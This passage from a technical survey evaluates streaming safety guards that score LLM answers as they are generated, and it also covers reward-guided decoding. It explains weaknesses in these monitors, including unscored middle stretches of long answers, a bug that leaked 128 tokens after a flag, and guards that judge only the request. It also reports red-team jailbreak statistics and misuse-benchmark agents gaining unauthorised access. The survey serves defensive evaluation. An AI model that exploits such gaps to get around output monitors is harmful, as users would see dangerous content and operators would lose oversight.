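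These pieces don't overlap, so by the rule above, any passage longer than one token may be split between them. They still helped a great deal, which suggests that a guard can often recognise a harmful passage from part of it. But Chen and colleagues built most of their tests by surrounding a self-contained harmful text with unrelated material. In a real answer, the harmful sentence may depend on what came before it, so separating the two could make the harm harder to recognise than it was in these tests.

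### One window at the start and one at the end

HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, Lenin and colleagues score two windows, one anchored at the start of the answer and one at the end. Where the windows overlap, each token gets the higher of its two scores. They use both because a guard that reads only the end would miss harm at the beginning, and one that reads only the start would miss harm placed after a long stretch of filler, a weakness an earlier model in the same line had.

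The two windows reportedly cover roughly twice the training length. They cover less of the answer itself, because the 2,048 tokens also have to hold the user's request and a short preamble that defines safe and unsafe answers. If these take up 512 tokens and both windows include them, each window has room for 1,536 tokens of the answer, and the two together cover 3,072.

| Length of answer | Overlap between windows | Tokens in neither window |
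|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tokens | 572 | None |
| 3,072 tokens | None | None |
| 5,000 tokens | None | 1,928, in the middle |

When an answer is 3,072 tokens long, the guard's two windows cover all of it, but neither window contains the whole of a passage that crosses the boundary between them. In a 5,000-token answer, the windows cover only the beginning and end, so the middle, nearly two-fifths of the text, gets no score. Someone who knows the window lengths could exploit this gap.

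The scheme also suits a finished answer better than a stream. While the model is still writing, nobody knows where the final window will begin. A service could move the second window along with the newest token, which would eventually cover the whole answer, but the guard would have to reread up to 1,536 tokens after each move. If the service waits for the end, users will already have seen the text by the time the guard checks the second window, unless the service has held it back.

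### Carrying a summary of the earlier text

A guard can avoid rereading by keeping a running state, a set of numbers that it updates with each token. In HaloGuard 2.0, 18 of the 24 layers keep a state of fixed size, and the other six keep a growing record of all earlier tokens. Lenin and colleagues measured about 22 milliseconds per new token, whether the answer so far was 128 or 1,024 tokens long. The state reduces the computation needed to follow long answers, but it doesn't ensure that the guard will score them accurately past its training length, so long answers still need the windows.

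*PGuard* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares guards with and without a running state. All versions read the activations of the model that is writing the answer. The stateless version scores each token using only the activations at that position, but the score can still reflect earlier text because the model computes those activations from the whole prefix.

The second version keeps running averages of the activations,

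mₜ = α hₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁, with α = 1 − e^(−1/λ),

where hₜ stands for the activations at token *t* and λ sets how slowly older tokens fade. A token *n* positions back has e^(−n/λ) times the weight of the newest one. If λ were 100, a token 100 positions back would count 37% as much as the newest, and one 500 positions back less than 1%. The guard keeps several averages with different values of λ, so some of them follow the last few words and others a longer stretch. The third version uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of its old state to keep at each token.

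The table gives average F1 on eight sets of labelled answers, for guards attached to two different models.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No running state | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Running averages | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| GRU | 0.845 | 0.860 |

Both kinds of state helped on both models, and the best of these guards slowed the model's output by less than 3%. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from remembering distant text. The labels describe complete answers and don't show which answers depend on much earlier text, so some of the gain may come from smoothing erratic scores. On requests about cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, though, the stateless version did best with Qwen3.5-9B (0.833, against 0.789 for the GRU and 0.773 for the running averages).

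### Scoring every tenth token

A guard can read every token without scoring at each one. *PGuard* describes sampled scoring, in which the guard computes a risk score once every *p* tokens. The versions with a running state still update it at each token, so the next score reflects the skipped tokens. Setting *p* to 10 skips nine-tenths of the scoring work and, for the running-average version on Qwen3.5-9B, cut the loss of output speed from about 4.2% to 2.0%.

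Scoring only every tenth token can delay detection by up to nine tokens. In the hotel example, the offending sentence starts at token 81, and a guard that scored every token fired at token 86. A guard that gave scores only at tokens 80, 90, 100 and so on would fire at token 90 at the earliest, raising exposure from six tokens to at least ten. The Alibaba team considers this delay acceptable because most risks develop over phrases and passages. That seems right for a long set of instructions, but less so for a telephone number or an insult. The team measured how early the guard fires using scores at every token, so its results don't include this delay.

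Sampling can also miss harm if the score rises only briefly. A run of five high scores falls between two sampled positions half the time. A running state should make this less likely, since it keeps evidence from earlier tokens. In one test, about 93% of the texts flagged by the running-average versions of the guards had at least 50 high scores in a row, compared with 60–69% for the stateless versions. Operators who want to save money by sampling therefore have a further reason to choose a guard with a running state.

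### Judging the answer together with the request

The answer "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless if the user asked for soup but may be harmful if the user asked for a poison. Lenin and colleagues use this example to explain why their guard reads the request as context, although it scores only the answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces the guard LLaDA-Guard, likewise defines the task as deciding whether a response is unsafe given the prompt. A forecast also needs the request, as in the case of the long harmless story followed by dangerous instructions.

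Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another that read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which first checks the request and then checks the answer in batches of tokens, with the request still in view. Participants tried to break each system and get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious failure of the system if it worked on more than five of the questions and got at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give.

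| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Answer judged together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |

The rate fell by about half, but there were only 15 failures. If both systems had been equally easy to break, chance would have produced a split at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation because Cunningham and colleagues later built a system that judged requests and answers together, used less compute, and had nearly the same rate, with 5 failures in 569,000 attempts.

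The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the request, however. The new classifier was also larger than the one that previously read the answers, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much. Some answers can't be judged without the request, and that is at least as strong a reason to include it as the experiment.

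Including the request takes up room in the window. If a service added a 300-token request to each of NVIDIA's 250-token windows, the guard would have to process more than twice as much text. But a guard that keeps a running state, or stores its computations for earlier tokens, needs to read the request only once.

A guard that reads the request may also judge little else, as Lenin and colleagues found with their first guard. They tested it on 332 matched pairs, in which one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. It flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless answer, which it should sometimes have done if it had been reading the answers and making mistakes.

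## How well do guards catch harm that begins late?

The guard that judged almost nothing but the request in Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs had done reasonably well on ordinary test sets. Few harmful answers in those sets begin with safe text, so late harm needs separate tests. How much those tests matter depends on how common late harm is.

### How often harm begins late

Published figures for how often harm begins late range from almost never to almost always. Lenin and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the harmful answers in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set start with safe text. Kavumba and colleagues took the 813 harmful answers in their timing test from QwenGuardTest, a public set that marks the first unsafe sentence of each answer, and in 91% of them that is the opening sentence. But Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kelp* that the first harmful word is among the first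 ten words in only 1.25% of their samples.

Part of the gap comes from how each team measures the onset. Suppose an answer begins, "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide that you can follow to pick your neighbour's lock." The first harmful word is arguably "pick", which is the twelfth, so Kelp's count places the onset after the first ten words. QwenGuardTest places it in the first sentence. HaloGuard 2.0 places it at the first character if the judge model quoted this whole sentence as the earliest harmful passage.

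The answers also come from different kinds of models. Lenin and colleagues got compliant harmful answers from models with reduced safety training. Li, Wu and colleagues collected answers of up to 2,048 tokens from the models their guard is supposed to protect, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. Models like these may hedge before they comply. In one *Kelp* example, an answer by Qwen3-8B opens with a disclaimer that the exercise is purely hypothetical and defensive, and only later explains how to find vulnerabilities and reach customer data.

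These figures matter for training as well as testing. Kelp's training loss treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless, and Li, Wu and colleagues cite the 1.25% figure to support this. The same rule would contradict the labels of nearly all the harmful answers in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set.

When harm begins can depend on the definition used, even within one dataset. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes records of AI agents carrying out a harmful plan as a series of smaller requests. The original labels mark the request at which the plan's goal becomes achievable. But the agents had often done something concretely harmful several requests earlier, such as gaining unauthorised access. The benchmark's developers therefore used a language model to mark the point just before the first such action in 1,164 harmful records. A monitor that fires between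 the two points is on time by the original labels but late by the new ones. The model found no concretely harmful action in 105 records.

An operator therefore can't look up a particular service's rate of late harm in any of these datasets. That rate depends on how the service's model tends to comply and on what the operator counts as harm.

### What an overall score can hide

In QwenGuardTest, about 73 of the 813 answers (9%) turn harmful after the first sentence. StreamGuard, the forecasting guard built by Kavumba and colleagues, missed about 40 of the 813 (4.9%) and stopped about 20 more too late. These roughly 60 failures could be among the 73 answers that turn harmful late or among the rest.

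| Where the 60 failures fall | Harm in first sentence, stopped on time | Harm later, stopped on time |
|---|---|---|
| All among the later onsets | 740 of 740 | 13 of 73 |
| Spread evenly | 685 of 740 | 68 of 73 |
| All among the first-sentence onsets | 680 of 740 | 73 of 73 |

The guard may have missed more than half of the answers that turn harmful later, only a handful, or none. All three cases give the same overall figure of 92.6% on time.

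The timing measure has a deadline but no earliest allowed stopping point, so a guard that stops too early also gets full credit. Kavumba and colleagues put the deadline at the end of the marked sentence because such sentences usually open with neutral words, which leaves the exact start of the harm unclear.

F1 can also stay high when a guard misses late-onset harm. A guard that missed every late-onset answer in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set, but caught all the other harmful answers and raised no false alarms, would have an F1 of 98.9.

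Li and colleagues report that their Streaming Content Monitor scores above 95, comparable to guards that read whole answers, after seeing only the first 18% of tokens on average. In the hotel's 120-token answer, that is about 22 tokens, and the disclosure begins at token 81. Stopping at token 22 would protect the resident, but it would also cut off every harmless answer with the same opening. The 18% average is impressive if the harm has usually begun by then, but otherwise the guard is stopping answers for some other reason.

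### Judging the request instead of the answer

Lenin and colleagues designed 332 matched pairs to detect this. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless answer to the same request. They finalized the set before generating any of the corrective training data, and none of its requests appear in the training sets.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the guard flagged each kind of answer at the observed rate, but its two verdicts on a pair were independent.

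| The guard fired on | Pairs | Share | Share if the verdicts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful answer only | 46 | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Both answers | 152 | 45.8% | 27.3% |
| Neither answer | 134 | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| The harmless answer only | 0 | 0% | 18.5% |

Lenin and colleagues put most weight on the fact that the guard never flagged only the harmless answer in a pair. A perfect guard wouldn't either, so this doesn't prove on its own that the guard was judging the request. But a perfect guard would give the two answers different verdicts in every pair, and this one gave them the same verdict in 86% of pairs, so something common to the two answers must have decided most of its verdicts.

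The topic or the vocabulary could still explain that, since the two answers use similar words. The timing of the verdicts is stronger evidence that the guard is reacting to the request. On the harmful answers, the guard's median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset. In the hotel's answer, that would be token 41, where the guest starts to read about the food stalls. Lenin and colleagues also found that 37.4% of false positives on the ordinary test sets, from an intermediate version of the guard, came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, the score was 0.59 for harmless answers that the guard went on to flag and 0.24 for those it let through. One token contains very little information about an answer, so nearly all of that difference must come from the request.

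A guard that fires before harm begins isn't always mistaken, because harm can sometimes be predicted. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, offers some evidence of this for SingProbe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. The team took 500 requests, each with the harmless opening of an answer, and recorded the score at the end of the opening. They then sampled eight continuations of each opening. About 2% of the continuations were harmful in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The score therefore helped predict harm before any had appeared. Still, most continuations in the highest group were harmless, so a guard that stopped all of them would have stopped more harmless continuations than harmful ones.

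A guard that judges only the request can't do well on matched pairs, because each request appears with one harmful answer and one safe answer. The same guard would score very well in a service where a certain request led to harm nine times in ten. The pairs show what a guard reacts to, but an operator can't convert the 13.9% into an error rate for real traffic.

Other guards also fire too early. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the harmful words in 300 answers and compared the first marked word with the point where each guard fired. The largest versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both fired near the beginning much more often than harm began there. Fang and colleagues suspect that these guards react to isolated keywords, which is a different fault from judging the request but also makes them fire early.

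The NExT-Guard paper reports that its guard's alarms had roughly the same distribution as the marked onsets. This is only limited evidence that the guard fires at the right time, because it could fire too early in some answers and too late in others and still match the overall distribution. The comparison also used answers selected to have harm that was easy to locate.

### What training on late onsets gains and costs

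HaloGuard 2.0's second training set, which has many answers where harm begins late, was meant to make the guard judge the answer rather than the request. On the ordinary test sets, F1 rose most, by 17.4 and 13.0 points, on the two sets that consist mostly of harmless answers. Many of those answers respond to requests that sound harmful, so a guard that judges the request would do worst there. Across all six sets, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

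The released guard averages the parameters of the original and corrective guards, which improves the overall score but loses some ability to catch late harm. In an earlier round of the work, Lenin and colleagues compared such an average with the corrective guard alone, using the same stopping rule for both. They use onset recall to measure how well a guard catches harm that begins partway through an answer.

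| Guard | Onset recall | Mean F1 on ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two guards | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective guard alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

The corrective guard gains 25 points of onset recall and loses 4.7 points of F1. Whether that is worth it depends on how often harm begins late. If 2.2% of a service's harmful answers start with safe text, 25 more points of recall on those answers means catching about half a percentage point more of all harmful answers, which would hardly justify the loss. If most harmful answers start with safe text, as in Kelp's sample, the corrective guard looks like the better choice. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving it more weight where catching harm early matters more than overall F1.

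These gains may look larger on the matched pairs than they would elsewhere, because the same pipeline produced the pairs and the corrective training data. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that this favours guards trained on that data. Scores on the pairs can also be misleading. When an early version of the training set used different generators for the harmful and harmless answers, the guard's accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the ordinary test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers attribute part of this discrepancy to the guard learning to recognise the generators' styles.

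Ant Group's team built a separate benchmark, SingStreamBench, mostly by altering answers from existing datasets. They put background information or a disclaimer before a harmful answer, or combined a harmful question with up to three harmless ones so that safe text comes first. The benchmark also contains refusals of harmful requests and harmless continuations of openings that led to harm in other answers. The full version has 2,428 answers, and a hand-checked version has 210.

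The team measured token-level AUC, the probability that a guard scores a randomly chosen harmful token higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The table compares results on SingStreamBench and FineHarm, Li and colleagues' dataset with word-level labels.

| Guard | FineHarm | SingStreamBench, hand-checked | SingStreamBench, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (range over two sizes and two modes) | 0.946–0.955 | 0.868–0.890 | 0.828–0.853 |
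| Probe, all tokens weighted equally | 0.947 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Probe, weighted as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

The guards score almost the same on FineHarm, but Qwen3Guard-Stream falls well behind on SingStreamBench. The three probes share the same training data and architecture, so the differences between them come from the training loss. Giving the most harmful-looking tokens the most weight, as Cunningham and colleagues do in Constitutional Classifiers++, improved the score much more on SingStreamBench than on FineHarm. This is the best evidence so far that their method helps with late harm in particular, though it comes from Ant Group's reproduction. The scores are AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, so they don't show how many harmful tokens a user would have read before each guard fired.

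### Answers cut off where the guard fired

The best evidence that guards stop answers soon enough comes from Anthropic, where Sharma and colleagues tested their Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 attempts to get information about chemical weapons. The request classifier and the answer classifier blocked 96.70% of the attempts between them. When only the answer classifier fired, the researchers cut the answer at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, to simulate what a user would have read. A language model then compared each fragment with an answer from a model trained only to be helpful, and judged 117 fragments still harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

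This result is reassuring about the misuse the system was built to prevent, because someone trying to make a weapon needs detailed instructions, and a fragment that breaks off early is usually of little use. The system achieved it while raising refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The result also suggests that a guard can learn to stop in time without labels marking where harm begins, since this one learned from a single label for each whole answer.

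The 1.17% figure understates how often the answer classifier acts too late, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the request classifier blocked, where timing didn't matter. The answer classifier's own rate would be 2.3% if it alone stopped 5,000 of the attempts, and 11.7% if it alone stopped 1,000.

The 117 fragments also come only from answers that the guard did stop. About 330 attempts got past both classifiers. Many of these may have produced nothing useful, but any answer the guard missed because the harm began late would be among them. The test doesn't sort answers by when the harm begins, so it can't show whether late harm was harder to catch. Its standard also suits weapons instructions better than insults, because half a synthesis route may be harmless compared with a complete one.

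The simulation assumes that the user receives nothing after the guard fires, which isn't always true. When people tried to break an earlier prototype, one of them seemed to find a method that worked on almost any question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output. The hotel's whole answer is 120 tokens long, so with the same error a guest could have read all of it even if the guard had fired at the first word.

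### A test that an operator could run

An operator who wants to know how a guard handles late harm can combine the best features of these tests:

1. Have the service's own model write harmless openings of several lengths, for example 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens. Some should be disclaimers, refusals or answers to the harmless part of a question.
2. Have one generator continue each opening in two ways, one harmful and one harmless. Also produce pairs with no opening, in which one answer is harmful from the start. The operator then knows the onset exactly, and people can check the labels.
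3. Use the same harmful passages at every depth, so that differences in the results come from the depth and not from the kind of harm.
4. Save the complete answers and feed them to the guard in the same pieces, and with the same delays, as in the real service. Record where the guard first fires and the last token the user would have received.

Replaying saved answers also allows guards to be compared fairly. *AERIC* (2026), which introduces a monitor for harmful dialogue, replays every guard over the same finished answers, so a guard can't look better just because it got easier ones. False stops are hard to count in a live service, but replay solves this because the rest of the answer already exists.

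The openings should come from the service's own model because timing seems to depend strongly on which model wrote the text. Li, Wu and colleagues trained their guard on one model's answers and tested it on another's. Performance fell noticeably when the models came from different families, and fell most when a single flagged token was enough to stop an answer.

Some test examples should open with a refusal, because an earlier HaloGuard model could miss harmful content that followed a single sentence of refusal. The harm should also begin at several depths, because later harm isn't always harder to catch. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), one guard did slightly better on some late harm because it contrasted with the ordinary opening.

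Each harmful answer then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the guard fires before the onset, on time, late or never. "On time" could have the same deadline as in Kavumba and colleagues' test, except that alarms before the onset would be counted separately. If the guard stops the harmless answer in a pair, that counts as a false stop. Because the two answers share an opening, a guard that fires during the opening stops both.

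Here are invented results for 100 pairs at each depth. Each harmful passage is 60 tokens long. On average, users read 8 of those tokens when the guard catches the harm on time, 35 when it catches it late and all 60 when it misses it.

| Safe tokens before the harm | Fired before onset | On time | Late | Missed | Mean exposure | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94 | 3 | 3 | 10 tokens | 4 |
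| 50 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 10 | 14 tokens | 15 |
| 200 | 20 | 52 | 11 | 17 | 18 tokens | 24 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 30 | 12 | 27 | 23 tokens | 36 |

This guard catches immediate harm well, but when harm begins after 1,000 tokens, it fires at the right time in fewer than a third of the answers. It would still do well on a test like QwenGuardTest. If 91% of the harmful answers had no safe opening and the rest were spread evenly over the other three depths, its on-time score would be 92% by Kavumba and colleagues' definition, which counts alarms before the onset as on time.

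The mean exposure at 1,000 tokens is 23 harmful tokens, but hardly any user reads close to that many. Most read fewer than ten, and more than a quarter read the entire passage. An operator should therefore look at the whole distribution, especially for harms where the last few tokens complete something dangerous.

A hundred pairs per depth is close to the minimum for a useful result. If the guard misses 10 of 100 answers, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%. The hand-checked version of SingStreamBench has 210 answers of six kinds, or 35 of each on average, which is enough to reveal a large weakness but not to compare two similar guards.

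Joining a harmful passage to an unrelated opening can also create an abrupt change of subject, which a guard may learn to detect. It would then do better on the test than on answers that drift into harm gradually. The operator can check for this by adding test answers that the model wrote in one piece and that turn harmful late, and by joining harmless passages to the same openings just as abruptly.

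The guard will stop far more harmless answers in this test than in ordinary use, because half of the test's answers are harmful and the harmless ones closely resemble them. Ant Group's team found that SingProbe flagged at most 0.04% of answers on average across five sets of mostly ordinary questions, including mathematics and programming. An operator needs both figures, because the one from ordinary questions shows how often the guard will annoy users overall, while the one from matched pairs shows how it affects people such as nurses and security engineers, whose harmless questions look most like harmful ones.

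## What happens when text is chosen or trained to please a partial score?

A guard's scores don't change a saved answer, but they do affect which text is produced when a company uses them to choose among openings for an answer or to train its model. Both procedures favour overrated text, just as the chess program's search favoured overrated moves.

### Scores that steer the writing

Most of the research on this uses rewards instead of harm scores, so a high number is good. A reward model is a program that scores how good an answer is. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better one. The standard formula, called Bradley-Terry, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

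P(answer 1 is preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ again turns a number of any size into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, and a process reward model scores the steps of an unfinished one. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) credits outcome reward models to Cobbe and colleagues, who trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, and process reward models to Lightman and colleagues. Both groups worked on mathematics. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compare a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct, with a value model, which predicts from an unfinished answer whether the final answer will be correct. The difference is much like that between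 harm so far and expected harm.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means generating N complete answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. A program can also search by proposing several next steps, scoring each partial answer, dropping those with low scores and continuing from the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this kind of search to the tree search of game-playing programs.

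Reward-guided decoding applies the score at every token. In the version that Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, analyse, each candidate token *v* gets the score

log P(*v* | request, prefix) + β r(prefix + *v*),

and the software picks the next token according to these scores. The model itself doesn't change. The number β sets how much the reward counts against the model's own preference.

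In the hotel example, the token after the fourth sentence was "Call" with probability 0.1. "Call" raised the forecast of harm to 0.41, and any other token lowered it to 0.01. Let the reward be minus the forecast and β be 5. The probability of "Call" then falls from 0.1 to about 0.015, and the expected harm falls from 0.05 to about 0.016. If the reward is instead minus the harm so far, the probabilities don't change, because nothing has been disclosed yet and every option gets a reward of 0.

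### Choosing between two openings

Suppose a company grades harm from 0 to 1 and is choosing between two openings for an answer. Opening A has a harm-so-far score of 0.1. When the model completes it, half of the finished answers score 0.2 and half score 1.0, for an average of 0.6. Opening B is blunter and has a harm-so-far score of 0.3, but the rest of the answer adds no harm, so the finished answer also scores 0.3.

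| What the company scores | A | B | Its choice | Average final harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | 0.1 | 0.3 | A | 0.6 |
| Exact expected harm | 0.6 | 0.3 | B | 0.3 |
| Harm of the best possible ending | 0.2 | 0.3 | A | 0.6 |

Choosing the text with the least harm so far doubles the final harm. Choosing by coin toss would give an average final harm of 0.45, so the company would do better not to use this score. The chess program made the same mistake when it chose a line scored at −1 over one scored at −3.

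An exact expected-harm score can't fail in this way, because it equals each opening's average final harm. But that average depends on how the answer is finished. If the company samples four endings for opening A and keeps the least harmful, A ends at 1.0 only when all four are bad, which happens one time in sixteen. A's average is then 0.25, which makes it the better choice. A company that changes how it selects endings therefore also has to recalculate the score to keep it exact.

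### More choice, worse answers

Real forecasts contain errors, and choosing the lowest score favors openings whose harm is underestimated. Suppose 98% of a model's openings have accurate scores, with final harm spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. The other 2% score 0.05 but end at 0.6 because the harm comes late. The company samples several openings and keeps the one with the lowest score.

| Openings sampled | Chance of choosing one with late harm | Average score of the choice | Average final harm |
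|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.46 |

Selection works well with four openings. With 64, the final harm is higher than with no selection, because the sample usually includes at least one opening that leads to harm late in the output, and such an opening always gets the best score. The score keeps improving as the number of openings grows, so an operator who watches only the score would see no reason to stop at four. Nobody in this example intends to delay harm, and the model never changes.

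*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies this bias in beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step. It traces the general idea to Thrun and Schwartz, who showed in 1993 that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. It also cites experiments from 2023 in which the true quality of answers chosen by best-of-N with an imperfect reward model fell once N passed a certain size. Best-of-N scores finished answers, so judging the whole text doesn't remove the problem, although a partial score has more ways to be wrong.

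Errors can also accumulate when a program selects text at every step. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 that found local errors in a process score compound over long texts. For example, if a search keeps a good partial answer with probability 0.95 at each step, it still has one after 20 steps only about 36% of the time.

### Reward models on unfinished answers

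Many systems apply an outcome reward model to prefixes. In their first theorem in the 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on full answers can give prefixes any scores. The training loss depends only on the scores of complete answers, so it is the same for two models that score those identically, however differently they score prefixes. In the extreme case, every prefix scores 0 and the whole reward comes with the last token. Guiding decoding with such a model would have no effect until the final token.

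The theorem describes what training permits, which may differ greatly from what usually happens. A network that scores a full answer sensibly will probably also give a sensible score to the same answer without its last sentence, because the two texts are similar. It has less information when it scores only the first five tokens.

Rashid and colleagues propose cutting both answers in each training pair to the same length, for every length, and treating the prefix of the better answer as the better prefix. Their Lemma 2 states what this produces, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model:

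σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = P(answer 1 is preferred | prefix 1, prefix 2).

The difference in scores therefore gives the chance that an answer starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. This is a forecast, learned in much the same way as when Anthropic's developers gave every prefix the label of its finished answer.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this repair can still rank the wrong prefix first. Suppose the best answer to a request shares its opening with two poor answers, and the training data compare each of the three with a mediocre answer that opens differently. The best answer wins its comparison and the poor ones lose theirs, so the shared opening wins only one comparison in three and scores below the mediocre answer's opening.

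They raise the same objection to an exact average over rollouts. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the program chooses the second prefix, even though the best answer starts with the first.

They suggest scoring each prefix by its best possible ending instead:

V(prefix) = max over *v* of V(prefix + *v*).

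Training alternates between ordinary comparisons of complete answers and a penalty for breaking this equation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix scores higher than the prefixes of the best answer after this training.

Whether an average of 0 is a flaw depends on who finishes the answer. A program that keeps searching may find the ending that scores 6, but a service that lets its model finish alone gets −6 half the time. Rashid and colleagues argue that the value of a prefix shouldn't depend on the model they are trying to improve, but the purpose of a safety forecast is to predict how that particular model will finish. Scoring by the best ending makes the company choose opening A in the earlier table. When Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard on the least harmful rollout, it also stopped fewer harmful answers on time.

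For ordinary writing, the best-ending score earned the highest average rewards. On summaries of Reddit posts it averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the prefix-trained model, 1.15 for the average over rollouts and 0.98 without guidance. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the averages were 1.80, 1.63, 1.24 and 1.18, in the same order, but with only 50 prompts the gap between the first two could easily be chance. The dialogue rewards combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so they don't show how many answers were harmful.

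### How closely partial scores follow final ones

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested outcome reward models on prefixes of answers from the same kind of dialogue. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one full answer, and checked whether the prefix of that answer also scored higher. It scored higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

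Some of the reward models' shortfall must come from missing information, because five tokens usually don't contain enough to predict the final ranking well. When language models standing in for human judges compared the same five-token prefixes, they agreed with the final ranking in under 45% of cases.

Xie and colleagues want a process reward model to have score consistency, meaning that if one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's matching prefix. They prove that such a score guides a search to the best answer. But the condition is very demanding. If opening A has one ending that is better than opening B's and one that is worse, a consistent score must rate the two openings equally, so a search using it couldn't choose between them. Xie and colleagues also found that pursuing consistency alone could make a model worse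 at judging a prefix's content. Their method therefore drops training pairs when a second reward model ranks the prefixes differently. It raised the scores GPT-4 gave to outputs by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summaries and reasoning.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report much closer agreement in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. On 50 prompts from the helpful-and-harmless data, the correlation between the partial and final reward was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. The first block's score therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in final scores. The 0.97 comes late in the answer, though. Each block has 32 tokens and the answers stop at 128, so at least three-quarters of the text already exists by then. In the hotel's answer, the third block ends at token 96, well into the disclosure. Both rewards also come from the same reward model, so the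 correlation can't reveal harm that the model fails to detect in complete answers.

Selecting on these partial scores nevertheless made answers less harmful. Quamar and colleagues sampled many candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one, always keeping the candidate with the highest score. They compared this method with best-of-30, which uses the same amount of compute but scores only complete answers. GPT-4.1 judged whether each method's answers were more harmless than the unguided model's. On a set of harmful questions, the block-by-block method beat best-of-30 with all eight models, for example by 90.7% to 83.0% with Mistral-7B. This is direct safety evidence against the idea that selecting on a partial score generally makes harm worse. The method probably worked because the first block of a short answer to a harmful question shows whether the model will comply. Few 128-token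 answers have room for a long harmless passage before any harmful content.

Where a program cuts the text also matters. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that ends a segment where the model becomes uncertain about its next token, which tends to happen between one idea and the next. The program then accepts the segment or samples a new one, depending on its score. Ordinary reward models ranked prefixes that ended at these points almost as accurately as full answers, and the prefixes' scores followed the final score more closely than with segments of fixed length. The table shows results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The last two columns show how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded on two sets of harmful requests.

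| Method | Average reward | AdvBench | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.05 | 71% | 85% |
| Best of 20 complete answers | 7.61 | 67% | 88% |
| Segment by segment | 12.49 | 63% | 82% |

Segment-by-segment selection did better than selection among complete answers on every measure. The reward more than doubled, but most harmful requests still succeeded. The reward was computed by the same model that guided the search, on a different set of prompts, so its rise is weak evidence of greater safety. In this experiment, the kind of answer the reward model scored highly was a bigger problem than its use on prefixes.

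### When a search falls behind plain sampling

The clearest measurements of the effects of increasing selection come from mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of producing a given number of solutions to a problem. Repeated sampling writes each solution independently. Verifier-guided search develops the same number of partial solutions in parallel. At each step, it generates eight candidates for each partial solution, scores them all with a verifier (a value model or a process reward model), and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

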